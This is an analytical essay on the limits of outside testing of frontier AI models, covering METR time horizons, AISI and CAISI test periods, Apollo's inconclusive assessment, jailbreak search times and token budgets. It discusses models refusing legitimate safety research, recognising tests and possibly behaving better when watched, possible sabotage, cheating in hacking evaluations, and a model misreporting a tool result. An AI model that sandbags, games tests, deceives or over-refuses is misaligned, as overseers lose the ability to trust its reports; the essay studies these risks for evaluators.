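A model that never cheats can also be too capable for the test to measure reliably. METR measured an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview during a limited period in March 2026. The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* reports a result of at least 16 hours, with an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. Only five of the 228 tasks take a person 16 hours or longer. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable and stopped giving precise estimates in that range.

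To place the 50% point, METR needs some tasks that the model usually solves and some that it usually fails. With only five tasks at the top, the result depends heavily on which five they are. Suppose the model could reliably solve exactly half of all possible tasks of that length. Five tasks picked at random would include one to four solvable ones about 94% of the time, so the measured success rate could easily be 20% or 80%. Even if METR ran each task 100 times, it would learn very precisely how the model did on those five but not how it would do on others.

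METR had already seen this with an earlier Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.6, which it initially estimated at about 14.5 hours. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) quotes an interview in which METR's Joel Becker said that adding or removing a single task could have moved that estimate to something like eight or 20 hours.

The lengths of the long tasks are also less certain, because METR has human timings for few of them. In a note on its statistical assumptions, METR (2026) describes one approach suggesting that correcting for errors in task lengths could reduce the best models' 50% horizons by about 30%. It couldn't rule out a 60% reduction or no reduction. More model runs would not correct errors in the human times.

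The shortage was unsurprising. Most of the tasks in the original set took people eight hours or less. METR enlarged the set in January 2026, and within weeks it described the new version as "nearly saturated" in a progress report. The original project had deliberately done only what it needed to establish a trend across many models, because building and timing tasks was so expensive. That was sensible when the best models could manage tasks of about an hour. A trend over several years is also detectable despite large errors in individual measurements, but a decision about whether to release a particular model depends on that model's own figure.

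### The cost of longer tasks

METR pays its human testers at least $50 an hour. Lee calculates that timing one person on a 160-hour task, about a month of full-time work, would cost at least $8,000. Timing one person on each of twenty such tasks would cost at least $160,000 and take 3,200 hours, or 400 eight-hour person-days. Timing three people on each task would triple the cost and hours. These figures exclude the cost of writing the tasks and of failed attempts. Lee also doubts that METR could find enough experienced programmers, since many would have to leave their jobs for weeks.

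None of this work can be done in an access window of two or three weeks, but almost none of it requires access to the new model. An evaluator with 20 well-made long tasks could learn more about Mythos Preview in five days than one without them could in fifty. For tests of this kind, spending money between releases is probably more useful than spending it on extra staff during the access window. Models will eventually outgrow the tasks, however. If time horizons double every four to seven months, a model will catch up in eight to fourteen months with a task set that extends to four times the best current model's horizon.

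METR has tried to set upper limits on models' abilities with less testing. In June 2026, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on just 38 of its hardest software tasks. If the model had failed most of them, this short test would have been enough to set a limit. But Mythos 5 solved some that no public model had solved in METR's earlier evaluations, so METR couldn't set one. METR thought the results were consistent with the usual rate of progress and that the model was unlikely to fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks. It said a more confident assessment would need more time, more evaluations and more information from the developer.

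Since then METR has relied more on information from the developer. Its assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1 drew mainly on scores from 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an Anthropic staff member (METR, 2026). METR also had ten business days of access to run a small number of its own tests. For Claude Opus 5.5 it had the same length of access and used five tasks (METR, 2026). One of them, also used for Mythos 5.1, is a constrained version of a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Better models can keep improving on the best time, so the task can still measure progress after models would have passed a pass-or-fail task. But the result is hard to translate into hours of human work.

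METR (2026) judged Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Claude Fable 5.1, another Anthropic model, on tasks with checkable answers. It based this mainly on the model's strong result in that contest and on information from Anthropic. One good task and a candid developer can evidently be enough to detect a large improvement, but they give a much poorer idea of how far the model's abilities extend. METR remained uncertain whether Mythos 5.2 could fully automate AI research, though it thought this unlikely.

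METR published a broader set of tests in November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents the results for public models. METR estimates that some of the new tasks would take people far longer than any in the old set, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some are also more open-ended, and success on them is harder to check automatically. In one, METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI. Useful designs would have given METR an easy way to replace tasks that no longer test models well, but its staff didn't consider any of them useful.

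## Anthropic's releases: outside tests of a week or less

METR ran short of hard tasks when it tested Anthropic's recent models, and other outside testers have had too little time. The table gives the testing periods published for Anthropic's releases since February 2025. The entries up to Claude Opus 4.5 come from miclchen's timeline, which quotes Anthropic's system cards and METR's report. The later entries come mainly from Anthropic and METR directly. CAISI is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's counterpart of AISI.

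| Model and release | Tester | Reported period | What the figure measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | METR | Most of the work in one week | Working time |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, 29 September 2025 | AISI | From 22 September | Access window |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, 29 September 2025 | Apollo Research | Less than a week | Access window |
| Claude Opus 4.5, 24 November 2025 | AISI | 8 days from 13 November | Working time |
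| Claude Opus 4.5, 24 November 2025 | CAISI | One week, with at least 2–3 days of red-teaming | Access window |
| Claude Opus 4.6, 5 February 2026 | AISI | 3 working days | Working time |
| Claude Opus 4.6, 5 February 2026 | CAISI | One week | Access window |
| Claude Opus 4.6, 5 February 2026 | Apollo Research | Checkpoints on 24 and 26 January | Start of access only |
| Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, September 2026 | METR | 10 business days | Access window |
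| Claude Opus 5.5, 22 September 2026 | METR | 10 business days | Access window |

None of these tests lasted close to the EU Code's twenty business days. AISI got Sonnet 4.5 on a Monday and Anthropic released it the following Monday, which left five working days at most. Anthropic called this "fairly short notice" (quoted by miclchen). AISI's eight days with Opus 4.5 were probably calendar days, since eight working days would have run to the day of the launch. If so, AISI had six working days to test the model, and one more remained before the launch to act on the results. METR published its report on Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 4 April 2025, more than a month after the release.

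Short tests can still find problems the developer has missed. In a few days of testing, AISI found that Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 refused some of its requests for help with AI safety research, and it told Anthropic. Anthropic's own staff hadn't reported this as an obstacle, beyond occasionally having to reword a prompt. AISI found the problem because it used the models differently from Anthropic's engineers. According to the Opus 4.6 system card, Anthropic then reproduced the refusals and found that the models were reacting to wording common in misuse, such as justifying a request before being asked to. On Anthropic's test, the refusal rate fell from around 60% for the earlier models to 14% for Opus 4.6.

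### Two governments' tests of Opus 4.6

AISI spent its three working days testing only whether Opus 4.6 would sabotage AI safety research if an AI company used it internally. It found no sabotage, but its tests covered a limited number of scenarios. Anthropic published AISI's warning that a model might sabotage research extremely rarely, or only when it was confident that nobody would catch it. AISI tested an early snapshot, but later confirmed that its conclusions seemed to hold for the final model too.

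The drop in refusals made those three days more productive, because AISI can't tell whether a model would have sabotaged a task it refused. Opus 4.5 refused 60% of AISI's own safety research tasks, while Opus 4.6 refused 26%.

AISI also measured how well the models recognise a test, using its simulations and real conversations.

| Measure | Sonnet 4.5 | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions being evaluated | 11.4% | 11.0% | 2.3% |
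| Picks out the test from two conversations | 62% | 72% | 80% |
| Recognises a single conversation as a test | 15% | 12.5% | 45.5% |

Guessing would score 50% on the second measure, so Sonnet 4.5 was not much better than chance and Opus 4.6 clearly was. A tester who only counted how often the model mentioned a test would have concluded that evaluation awareness had fallen by about four fifths since Opus 4.5. The other two measures show that it had become more of a problem. (The two recognition measures came from asking the model directly, so they describe what it can tell when prompted rather than what it thinks about unprompted.)

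CAISI used its week to test Opus 4.6's hacking ability. It gave the model hundreds of challenges to solve alone and had it help human specialists with real tasks. Together, the specialists and the model found several previously unknown vulnerabilities in real software, which CAISI committed to reporting to the software's maintainers.

A failure in the same tests would have been less informative. Anthropic says CAISI used tens of millions of tokens. Even if CAISI had spent 99 million tokens on the 200 challenges and none on the work with specialists, each challenge would have had less than half a million. On METR's tasks, extra tokens had still helped GPT-5.1-Codex-Max up to about 5 million per attempt. CAISI's challenges may well have been shorter than METR's tasks, but if Opus 4.6 had failed many of them, a tight token budget would have been one of the first explanations to rule out.

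### Apollo's missing assessment

Apollo Research received one checkpoint of Opus 4.6 on Saturday 24 January 2026 and another on Monday 26 January. Anthropic released the model ten days later. The system card does not state how long Apollo had access, but miclchen reports that Apollo has indicated its testing period was shorter than the gap before the launch.

In preliminary tests, Apollo found no egregious misalignment, meaning no flagrant pursuit of goals the model's developers and users wouldn't want. But the model often said it thought it was being tested. Apollo concluded that it could not learn much about the model's alignment "without substantial further experiments", which it expected would take significant time to develop, so it gave no formal assessment. In a joint statement, Apollo and Anthropic tell readers not to treat the tests as evidence for or against the model's alignment.

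Apollo didn't describe the experiments it had in mind, but its reason for stopping suggests they would test how Opus 4.6 behaves when it believes its actions have real consequences. One approach is to make the simulations more convincing, with believable company files, colleagues who reply in character, and tasks as dull as ordinary work. Testers then have to run the new version, read the model's reasoning to see what revealed the test, and revise the simulation. Each round takes skilled people at least a day or so, and a more capable model may notice other signs of a test the next time.

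Testers could save effort by keeping the old simulations and discarding every run in which the model mentions a test, but the remaining runs may still include many in which the model recognised the test and didn't say so. Anthropic found high rates of this unspoken awareness in Opus 4.6. The remaining runs could also be unrepresentative, because the model may become suspicious mainly when a scenario offers an obvious chance to do something terrible, and those are the runs the tester most wanted to see.

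A more direct approach is to find the patterns of activity inside the model that represent "this is a test", suppress them, and see whether the model's behaviour changes. Anthropic did this with Opus 4.6, rerunning its behavioural audits and deception tests with the patterns suppressed. To do the same, an outside tester needs white-box access and time to learn the method.

Evaluation awareness can make misbehavior much harder to find. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of the runs it takes for real work, and never when it suspects a test. If it suspects a test in 20% of the runs, a tester who does 1,000 runs can expect about eight cases of misbehavior. If it suspects a test in 99% of the runs, the tester can expect 0.1 cases, and would need 80,000 runs to expect eight. The tester can pay for those runs, or pay people to build a more convincing simulation. If the model always suspects a test,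 only a more convincing simulation can help, however large the computing budget.

Apollo saw much more talk of testing than AISI, which saw it in only 2.3% of interactions. Both results can be right, because the two used different simulations and perhaps different checkpoints. AISI still listed evaluation awareness among the reasons its results might not hold outside a test. It reported its results with that warning, while Apollo decided that its result wasn't worth reporting as an assessment. Both choices are defensible. AISI had a narrow question and some comparisons between models, which remain informative even if none of the models behaved quite naturally.

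### What to infer from a missing conclusion

*When the evaluator becomes the evaluated*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, objects that Anthropic treated Apollo's outcome as a procedural footnote when it should have been "a flashing alarm". The critique is right that the outcome was important, but "footnote" is a little unfair, because Anthropic gave the outcome its own section and printed Apollo's statement in full, though on page 119 of a 213-page document.

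Apollo's silence doesn't imply that it found something terrible, but "no egregious misalignment" is little reassurance either. Suppose Apollo's preliminary tests would find nothing egregious in 99 out of 100 safe models, and also in 95 out of 100 dangerous models that recognise the tests. Finding nothing would then favour "safe" over "dangerous" by a ratio of 99 to 95, which is almost no evidence.

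Apollo specialises in this kind of evaluation, but the missing conclusion shows that its existing simulations were no longer good enough for a model that Anthropic was about to sell. Other testers' similar simulations probably weren't good enough either. Apollo had the same problem seven months later with GPT-6 Astra.

The episode also shows that Anthropic's release did not depend on Apollo reaching a conclusion. Anthropic had other evidence, including AISI's tests and its own, so releasing the model wasn't necessarily reckless. But a developer that can release without a conclusion has little reason to give the tester another month. It would be sensible to treat an inconclusive test the way the EU Code treats a developer's failure to find a qualified evaluator, and count the missing evidence as added uncertainty. The developer would then have to either say which other evidence fills the gap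 or delay the release.

### Anthropic's own tests

Anthropic began testing Opus 4.6 during training, long before outsiders received a snapshot. It tested several snapshots with normal safety training, several "helpful-only" snapshots without it, and the final release candidate. Different snapshots did best in different fields, so Anthropic judged dangerous capabilities by the highest score from any of them. An outsider with one snapshot for three days can't compare snapshots this way, and the one they receive might be weak in the field under test.

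Specialist teams for biology, hacking and AI research wrote up their findings, and a separate internal team criticised them. The company's responsible scaling officer and its chief executive then decided which safeguards the model needed.

Access to the model's internals also let Anthropic explain behaviour that an outsider could only have observed. In one test, a software tool returned 492 for a sum whose correct answer was 491, and Opus 4.6 told the user that the tool had returned 491. The transcript alone would not show whether this was a mistake or a lie. Anthropic traced the computation and found that the model had worked out the answer before it called the tool, and that this earlier answer had overridden the tool's. The wrong report therefore did not start as an attempt to deceive, but patterns associated with deception became active just afterwards, which suggests that the model then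 recognised its report as false.

Anthropic had more time and access than outside testers, but it still could not answer every question clearly. Opus 4.6's scores were roughly at the point where Anthropic could no longer easily rule out that the model could automate a junior researcher's work. The company therefore relied largely on staff impressions and a survey of 16 employees. None of them thought the model could fully replace such a researcher with current or near-future tools, though some thought it could if the software around it were powerful enough. In one automated test, the model performed more than twice as well with an experimental scaffold as with Anthropic's standard one. An outside tester with only a few days and a standard scaffold would probably have missed this.

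Anthropic also worked "under time pressure", using Opus 4.6 to debug the software for the model's own evaluation, analyse the results and fix problems. Anthropic acknowledges that a misaligned model could tamper with the tests meant to catch it. It didn't think this was a significant risk with Opus 4.6, partly because it had found no evidence of dangerous goals, but that finding relied partly on the evaluation the model had helped to run.

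### Whether outsiders need only check a part

Because the developer does so much of the testing, there is a case for giving outsiders a small share. They don't need to repeat every test, just as a financial auditor doesn't recheck every transaction. Anthropic said AISI's findings on Opus 4.6 "largely corroborate" its own, and three days of independent work is stronger evidence when it agrees with months of internal work.

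The value of a partial check depends on how the outsider chooses what to check. Suppose a system card makes 100 equally important claims, ten of which are wrong. An outsider who properly checks ten claims at random has about a two in three chance of finding at least one error. If only one claim is wrong, the chance is one in ten. Random checks can therefore expose a careless developer, but they are likely to miss a single important mistake. If the developer chooses the ten claims, the check may not even expose carelessness. Anthropic let AISI choose what to test in Opus 4.6 within the broad subject of misalignment, which is better than giving it a fixed list.

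The comparison with auditing also holds only if the outsider's check can fail independently of the developer's. When AISI and Anthropic both find no sabotage, they might both be right, or the model might have recognised both sets of tests. Anthropic's experiments suppressing the model's awareness of being tested give some protection against this, but the system card reports no outside check of them. Outside testers have little time, and it would make sense for them to use it to check evidence like this, on which many other conclusions depend, rather than to run another set of simulations.

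A partial check seems enough for claims that an outsider can reproduce, such as a benchmark score, a refusal rate or a known hacking ability. It's a poor substitute for a full test when the developer claims that a model has no dangerous hidden tendencies, because testing a sample of the model's behavior can't verify that. The outsider then needs more time or access closer to the developer's own.

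### From Mythos 5 to Fable 5.2

METR's later work for Anthropic had a narrower subject than AISI's or Apollo's. In its quick June test of Mythos 5, METR noticed that the model chose poor measures of success and prioritized the wrong information on an open-ended research task. The finding was useful because a score would have hidden these flaws in the model's research judgement.

METR had ten business days with Opus 5.5, twice as long as AISI had with Sonnet 4.5. METR examined whether using the model would dramatically accelerate AI research at Anthropic, and whether AI had already done so during the model's development. METR said its work wasn't meant to verify whether Anthropic had complied with any particular threshold in its policies, and it did not try to assess alignment. METR wrote the first draft of the summary, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR approved the final text.

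Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 concludes that the model is far from replacing the company's researchers, and that AI has not brought a sustained doubling in the pace of development. It adds that outside testing "produced findings consistent with this determination". That may well be true, but the support is modest, because results from five tasks could also be consistent with a somewhat faster pace of research.

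The case for the model's good behaviour rested largely on a different test, which METR did not check. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) reports that the model got the best scores yet on the company's automated audit, which covers thousands of simulated scenarios. The sentence before those scores names METR and another evaluator, Frontier Design, as outside testers. A reader could easily conclude that both evaluators' work supports the scores, but METR's summary shows that its work does not.

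The gap between a test and a release can also be long. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), they are the same underlying model, with stronger safeguards in the version for general use. METR's published observations date from 23 September, 47 days earlier, and describe an early snapshot. For its fuller view, METR refers readers to a later assessment of Anthropic that drew on much more internal information. The early start gave METR time to do that work, but the summary published at launch contains little information about what the last weeks of training added.

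Evaluation awareness kept rising on Anthropic's own measure. An automated investigator reviews transcripts from the audit and uses tools that read the model's internal activity, and a judge model scores each transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the model treated the situation as a test and this affected a real choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) lists the share of transcripts scoring 6 or more as 32% for Opus 5, 35% for Mythos 5.1, 36% for Opus 5.5 and 43% for Mythos 5.2.

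cheema's complaint is that the system card hardly estimates how the awareness changed the model's behaviour, in either direction or size. This matters for anyone deciding how much more testing to do. If suspicion mostly led the model to point out that a scenario looked artificial and then carry on, the audit would still be fairly informative. If it led the model to decline harmful actions it would otherwise have taken, 43% of the transcripts would be making it look safer than it is. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists the possibility that awareness is more common than the company believes among the limitations of its own argument. Outsiders can't measure any of this through ordinary access to the model, so ten more days of such access wouldn't settle it.

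### American tests before British ones

By the autumn of 2026, access to new models was a more basic problem for AISI than the length of its tests. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until the US government had tested them. Politico first reported the request on 24 September, and a British official confirmed it to Bloomberg the next day. The stated aim was to secure American systems before partners got the models. An American official called this the policy for every new frontier model, "because they're American companies".

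Anthropic had already withheld Mythos 5.1 from AISI before releasing it at the start of the month. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, reports that AISI would not get Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol or GPT-6 Luna either. This may help explain why OpenAI named no outside evaluator for Sol and Luna. Missing AISI's tests probably mattered little for those two models, since neither was a clear advance on earlier ones. It mattered more for Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic ranked with Fable 5.1 as having the strongest hacking abilities of any model it had released.

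The White House's request doesn't fully explain why AISI didn't test Mythos 5.1 before release. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* points out that Anthropic had also restricted Mythos 5 to selected American organisations after a US government review, yet still let AISI test it. Anthropic had since paused some outside hacking evaluations because of an incident that, it said, both failures in security controls and the model's own behaviour had contributed to. Either the request or this pause could have been reason enough to withhold Mythos 5.1 from AISI.

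AISI can't simply rely on American results, because the two institutes do different work. With Opus 4.6, AISI's published findings concerned sabotage and CAISI's concerned hacking. Testing in sequence also leaves less time for the institute that goes second. Suppose a developer sets a launch 12 calendar days ahead and the American tests take seven of them. AISI then has five days, perhaps including a weekend, instead of the 12 it would have had if both had started together. The developer could delay the launch by a week, but the request didn't require it to.

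The American institute's independence is also in question. It has become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), its staff now report informally to a White House office. If the same administration can decide who tests first and influence that tester, a later test by another government is a more useful check.

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed the restriction, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). American developers can again give AISI early access without defying the White House, but they don't have to. Neither the original request nor its reversal set a minimum number of days for the British tests.

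## The UK AI Security Institute: results that depend on hours and tokens spent

If a developer gives AISI less time, how much the institute misses depends on how quickly its tests produce findings. Its published figures on this cover the hours its experts needed to get past the safeguards of several models, and how scores on hacking and other long tasks change with the number of tokens a model may use.

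### Expert hours to a universal jailbreak

AISI's December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares tests of two leading AI systems released six months apart. In each test, an expert posing as an attacker looked for a universal jailbreak that would make the system answer requests for help with biological misuse. Finding one took 10 minutes on the earlier system because a publicly known weakness still worked. The later system required a new jailbreak, which took more than seven hours, about 40 times the effort.

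The two jailbreaks worked about equally well once the experts had found them. AISI had found a universal jailbreak in every system it had tested, and it says the jailbroken systems answer nearly as accurately as a similar model without safeguards. The stronger safeguards therefore delayed the experts but didn't stop them. An evaluator with four hours for each system would have reported a serious weakness in the first and nothing in the second.

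Safeguards haven't improved this much everywhere. *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on the website of the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, describes a model that took about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse but only about 10 minutes for other harmful requests. The speaker's explanation is that companies have invested in protecting a narrow set of subjects. AISI found similar differences between companies, and basic, widely available jailbreaks still worked on some recent systems. Models whose parameters anyone can download were especially hard to protect, since users can remove the refusals and switch off any monitoring.

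AISI's experts took six hours to break the hacking safeguards of GPT-5.5, which came out in April 2026. OpenAI reports that the resulting jailbreak worked on every malicious hacking request it had supplied. AISI's later tests of GPT-5.6 also often took only hours, so the hacking results show no sign of another fortyfold increase. All these figures cover different subjects and systems, so they shouldn't be read as a single trend. In February 2026, AISI also announced an automated attack that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems, so the expert hours could fall even if the safeguards improve.

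A model's general ability is a poor guide to how long the search will take. AISI compared models' scores on a standard science benchmark with how well they resisted attacks in a public competition, and the scores accounted for less than a tenth of the variation in resistance. Resistance seems to depend on how much work the developer has put into the defences. An evaluator setting a budget for safeguard testing should therefore ask what has changed in the safeguards since the last release, even if the model is hardly more capable.

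### The chance of missing one

Hours like these can be turned into a rough estimate of what a shorter search would miss. Suppose the median time to a finding is seven hours, so that half of all searches succeed by then. Suppose also that the rate is constant, which means that a search that has failed so far is as likely to succeed in the next hour as it was in the first. Every seven hours then halves the chance that the tester is still empty-handed, and after h hours the chance of having missed the weakness is:

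P(miss) = 2^(−h/7)

This gives a 50% chance of missing the weakness after seven hours, 25% after 14 and about 14% after 20. The chance falls to 5% after about 30 hours, or nearly four working days for one person, and to 1% after about 47. For a tester who worked for all of the EU Code's twenty business days, it would be one in several million.

That last figure is unreliable, partly because AISI's seven hours came from a single search, and estimating a median takes many. Even if the rate was constant, one search that took seven hours is compatible with a true median anywhere between about 1.3 and 190 hours (95% range). If the median were 190 hours, a 20-hour search would have a 93% chance of missing the weakness.

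Some systems are also better defended than others, and the tester doesn't know in advance which kind they are testing. If the median time to find a weakness is two hours for half of all systems and 70 hours for the other half, the median across all searches is still about seven and a half hours. But the chance of missing a weakness after 20 hours is now 41%, because searches of the well-defended systems usually fail in that time. Twenty hours without a finding would mean that the system is almost certainly well defended, and another 20 hours would have only an 18% chance of finding a weakness.

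The rate is unlikely to be constant within a search either. Testers try known weaknesses first, and if those fail, the chance of success per hour drops. A new jailbreak may then take hours to develop, with almost no chance of success until most of the work is done. If the tester later runs out of ideas, a second tester with a different background is probably worth more than another day from the first. But two testers who think alike may spend much of their time repeating each other's failed attempts, so 20 hours shared between them can be worth less than the formula implies.

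Each repair also requires a new search. OpenAI changed GPT-5.5's safeguards after AISI's six-hour finding, and the six hours are weak evidence of how long the new version would have held. If the testing period ends with the first finding, testers have no time to find out.

Outside the test, attackers may be less skilled but far more numerous. AISI expects that a novice would need much longer than its experts. Suppose a novice is 100 times slower and takes a median of 700 hours to find a weakness. If 2,000 novices each try for one hour, the chance that at least one finds it is 86%, the same as one expert's chance in 20 hours. Many novices would try the same things, which lowers the chance, but they could also share whatever worked.

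OpenAI takes a similar approach in its tests of GPT-6 Astra but counts attempts instead of hours. It reports how often the model gives no unsafe answers in a series of attacks, and how this changes as the series gets longer. A model that resists 99% of individual attacks would resist every attack in a series of 100 independent ones only 37% of the time. The tests measure the model's own resistance, without the additional safeguards that protect the released product.

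### Scores that rise with the token budget

Giving models more tokens used to make little difference in hacking tests. According to AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, from March 2026, older models often lost track of what they had done or couldn't recover from a mistake, so longer attempts mostly added cost. AISI and Irregular, a company that also tests models' hacking skills, then gave newer models much larger token budgets, up to 50 million per attempt in AISI's tests. Models from November 2025 onwards used 10 to 50 times the usual budget productively. About 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. With a limit of 10 million, the evaluators would have recorded those tasks as beyond the models' abilities.

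The success rate rose by roughly the same amount each time the budget doubled. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. The budget doubles about 4.6 times over that range, so each doubling adds a little over five percentage points. The first doubling takes an extra 2 million tokens per attempt, while the last, from 25 million to 50 million, takes an extra 25 million for about the same gain.

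AISI's *More compute, more capability*, from July 2026, expresses the effect as a time horizon. On its hacking tasks, the best models had an 80% time horizon of about two hours with 2.5 million tokens and about 14 hours with 50 million. AISI had earlier estimated, using the smaller budget, that this horizon doubles every 4.7 months, so going from two hours to 14 would take about 13 months. Testing with the smaller budget could therefore make a new model look only as capable as one from about a year earlier.

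The token budget also changes how fast models seem to be improving. For models from the past year, AISI found a trend about 60% steeper with 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million. If the smaller budget showed a doubling every five months, the larger one would show a doubling about every three. Anyone who tests a small advance lightly because it fits the trend may be relying on a trend drawn from tests that stopped too early.

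Longer tasks need more tokens, so a fixed token limit cuts off the longest tasks first, and those are usually the ones that matter most for safety. AISI compared 289 hacking and software tasks, taking the successful attempt with the fewest tokens for each, and found that a task that takes a person ten times as long needs roughly five to ten times the tokens. Its rule of thumb is thousands of tokens for a one-minute task, millions for an hour and billions for a week. Those round numbers rise faster than its own fitted relationship, so they are good only for orders of magnitude. One of AISI's tests, The Last Ones, is a simulated network attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. No model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens.

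### Why a small budget gives a lower bound

An attempt that reaches its token limit counts as a failure, even though it might have succeeded with more tokens. A larger limit keeps the earlier successes and may add new ones, so the score with 2 million tokens is a minimum for the score with 50 million. If the score is still rising at 50 million, it is also a minimum for what the model could score with a larger limit.

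This reasoning holds only if the successes are genuine, and in July 2026 AISI reported that it had found cheating in all of its hacking evaluations. The results also depend on what counts as a success. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), AISI's main paper on this question, let models submit up to 999 answers to a task and gave credit if any was right. Scores fell on most of the benchmarks when only a model's first or last answer counted. The paper's figures therefore show what a model can produce at some point in a long attempt, which is more than a user who can't recognise the right answer would get.

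They tested six models from Anthropic and OpenAI, released between May 2025 and March 2026, on five public benchmarks. TerminalBench consists of command-line tasks, and SWE-Bench Pro consists of repairs to real software. FrontierMath contains expert mathematics problems, Humanity's Last Exam contains expert questions from many fields, and HealthBench tests medical answers. The table gives the average gain when the budget rose from the top of the range that published evaluations typically use. The last column, calculated from the others, shows the gain per tenfold increase in tokens.

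| Benchmark | Typical budget (tokens) | Extended budget (tokens) | Gain (points) | Gain per tenfold increase (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TerminalBench | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6.3 |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

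The last column suggests that TerminalBench scores could still rise beyond typical budgets, although McFadyen and colleagues conclude that the two software benchmarks have little left to gain. The TerminalBench gain was small mainly because the budget rose by only about a third, and all six models were still improving at 10 million tokens. Published TerminalBench results also use very different budgets, some below 1 million tokens. AISI reports that raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on the software benchmarks by about 25%. Reports of a gain from extra computing should therefore state the starting budget.

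The averages hide large differences between models. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models' scores levelled off early, while the newer models' scores generally kept improving. A budget that was large enough for last year's model can therefore be too small for this year's, and an evaluator who reuses it may miss most of the progress.

The gain on Humanity's Last Exam was 15.5 points when the software gave models feedback on whether each answer was right, compared with 8.3 without it. Such feedback is fairly realistic for a hacking test, because an attacker usually finds out quickly whether an attack worked. It is less realistic for biology, where someone following a model's advice in a laboratory might wait weeks to find out.

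### When a flat curve justifies stopping

McFadyen and colleagues count a curve as level if it rises by less than one percentage point for each tenfold increase in tokens. They estimate this from the last doubling of the budget:

g = (score at the full budget − score at half the budget) / log₁₀ 2

Since log₁₀ 2 is about 0.3, a curve counts as level if the last doubling added less than about 0.3 points. With 100 tasks and five attempts at each, one success is worth 0.2 points, so a curve counts as still rising if just two attempts succeed during the last doubling. FrontierMath had only 12 tasks, so one success was worth 1.7 points. Its curve counts as level only if none of the 60 attempts succeeded during the last doubling, which could easily happen by luck.

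Curves can also level off for opposite reasons. On The Last Ones, two of the five models stopped improving before the 100-million-token limit. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was apparently too weak to get further, while Claude Mythos Preview had already completed most of the steps. More tokens wouldn't help much in either case, but Mythos Preview's curve is weak evidence of what it could do on a harder network.

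A score that has levelled off may still rise if the model uses its tokens differently. All six models' scores on HealthBench levelled off within 16,000 tokens, yet letting the models revise their answers added 14 points on a pass-or-fail version of the score. That figure overstates the gain because it counts the best of several answers. How the evaluator divides the token budget also matters. McFadyen and colleagues found that several short attempts could replace a long one most easily on question-and-answer tests, and least easily on tasks where the model works in a computer environment that changes during the attempt. Ten hacking attempts of 5 million tokens each are therefore probably a poor substitute for one of 50 million.

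It seems reasonable to stop raising the budget when this model's curve, not just its predecessor's, has been flat for several doublings and the task set still contains harder tasks the model could have solved. The evaluator should also read some of the failed attempts. If the model had given up, kept repeating the same steps or made an error it couldn't undo, more tokens would probably not have helped. If it was still making progress when it reached the limit, the curve isn't really flat. METR's results for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which gained little beyond 5 million tokens, come close to meeting these conditions.

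The decision also depends on how the evaluator will use the score. METR (2026) notes that a raw score is fine if, given a reasonable budget, it hardly changes with spending, but that the measure has to account for spending where the returns to it are high. If the curve is still rising when the evaluator can't afford to continue, an honest report gives the whole curve and the point where the money ran out. AISI is working on "minimum informative budgets", the budgets at which a model stops solving new tasks. It is also trying to predict results at large budgets from results at small ones. If a model scored 10%, 15% and 20% with 1, 2 and 4 million tokens, it would score about 38% with 50 million, assuming each doubling kept adding 5 percentage points. AISI lists the reliability of such forecasts as an open question.

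### Cost, throughput and people

Long attempts at hacking tasks are cheap. AISI paid an average of about $10 per attempt with a limit of 50 million tokens, and always less than $60. Irregular's most expensive tasks approached $100 per attempt. AISI's later paper used a set of 71 tasks. At AISI's average, five attempts at each would cost about $3,550, less than half the cost of timing one person on a single month-long task for METR.

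Connection speed may be a tighter limit than money. If all 355 of those attempts used their full token budget, they would need almost 18 billion tokens, which would take about a year at two million tokens an hour.

Irregular suggests choosing the budget per attempt that gives the lowest cost per success, which is the cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. Suppose an evaluator makes 100 attempts at a task. At $1 each, two succeed, so a success costs $50. At $4 each, 20 succeed, so a success costs $20. At $10 each, 25 succeed, so a success costs $40. The $4 budget gives the lowest cost per success, which is a good estimate of what an attacker would have to spend. But that budget may be too small to show whether the model can do a task at all, since models solve some tasks only with the largest budget.

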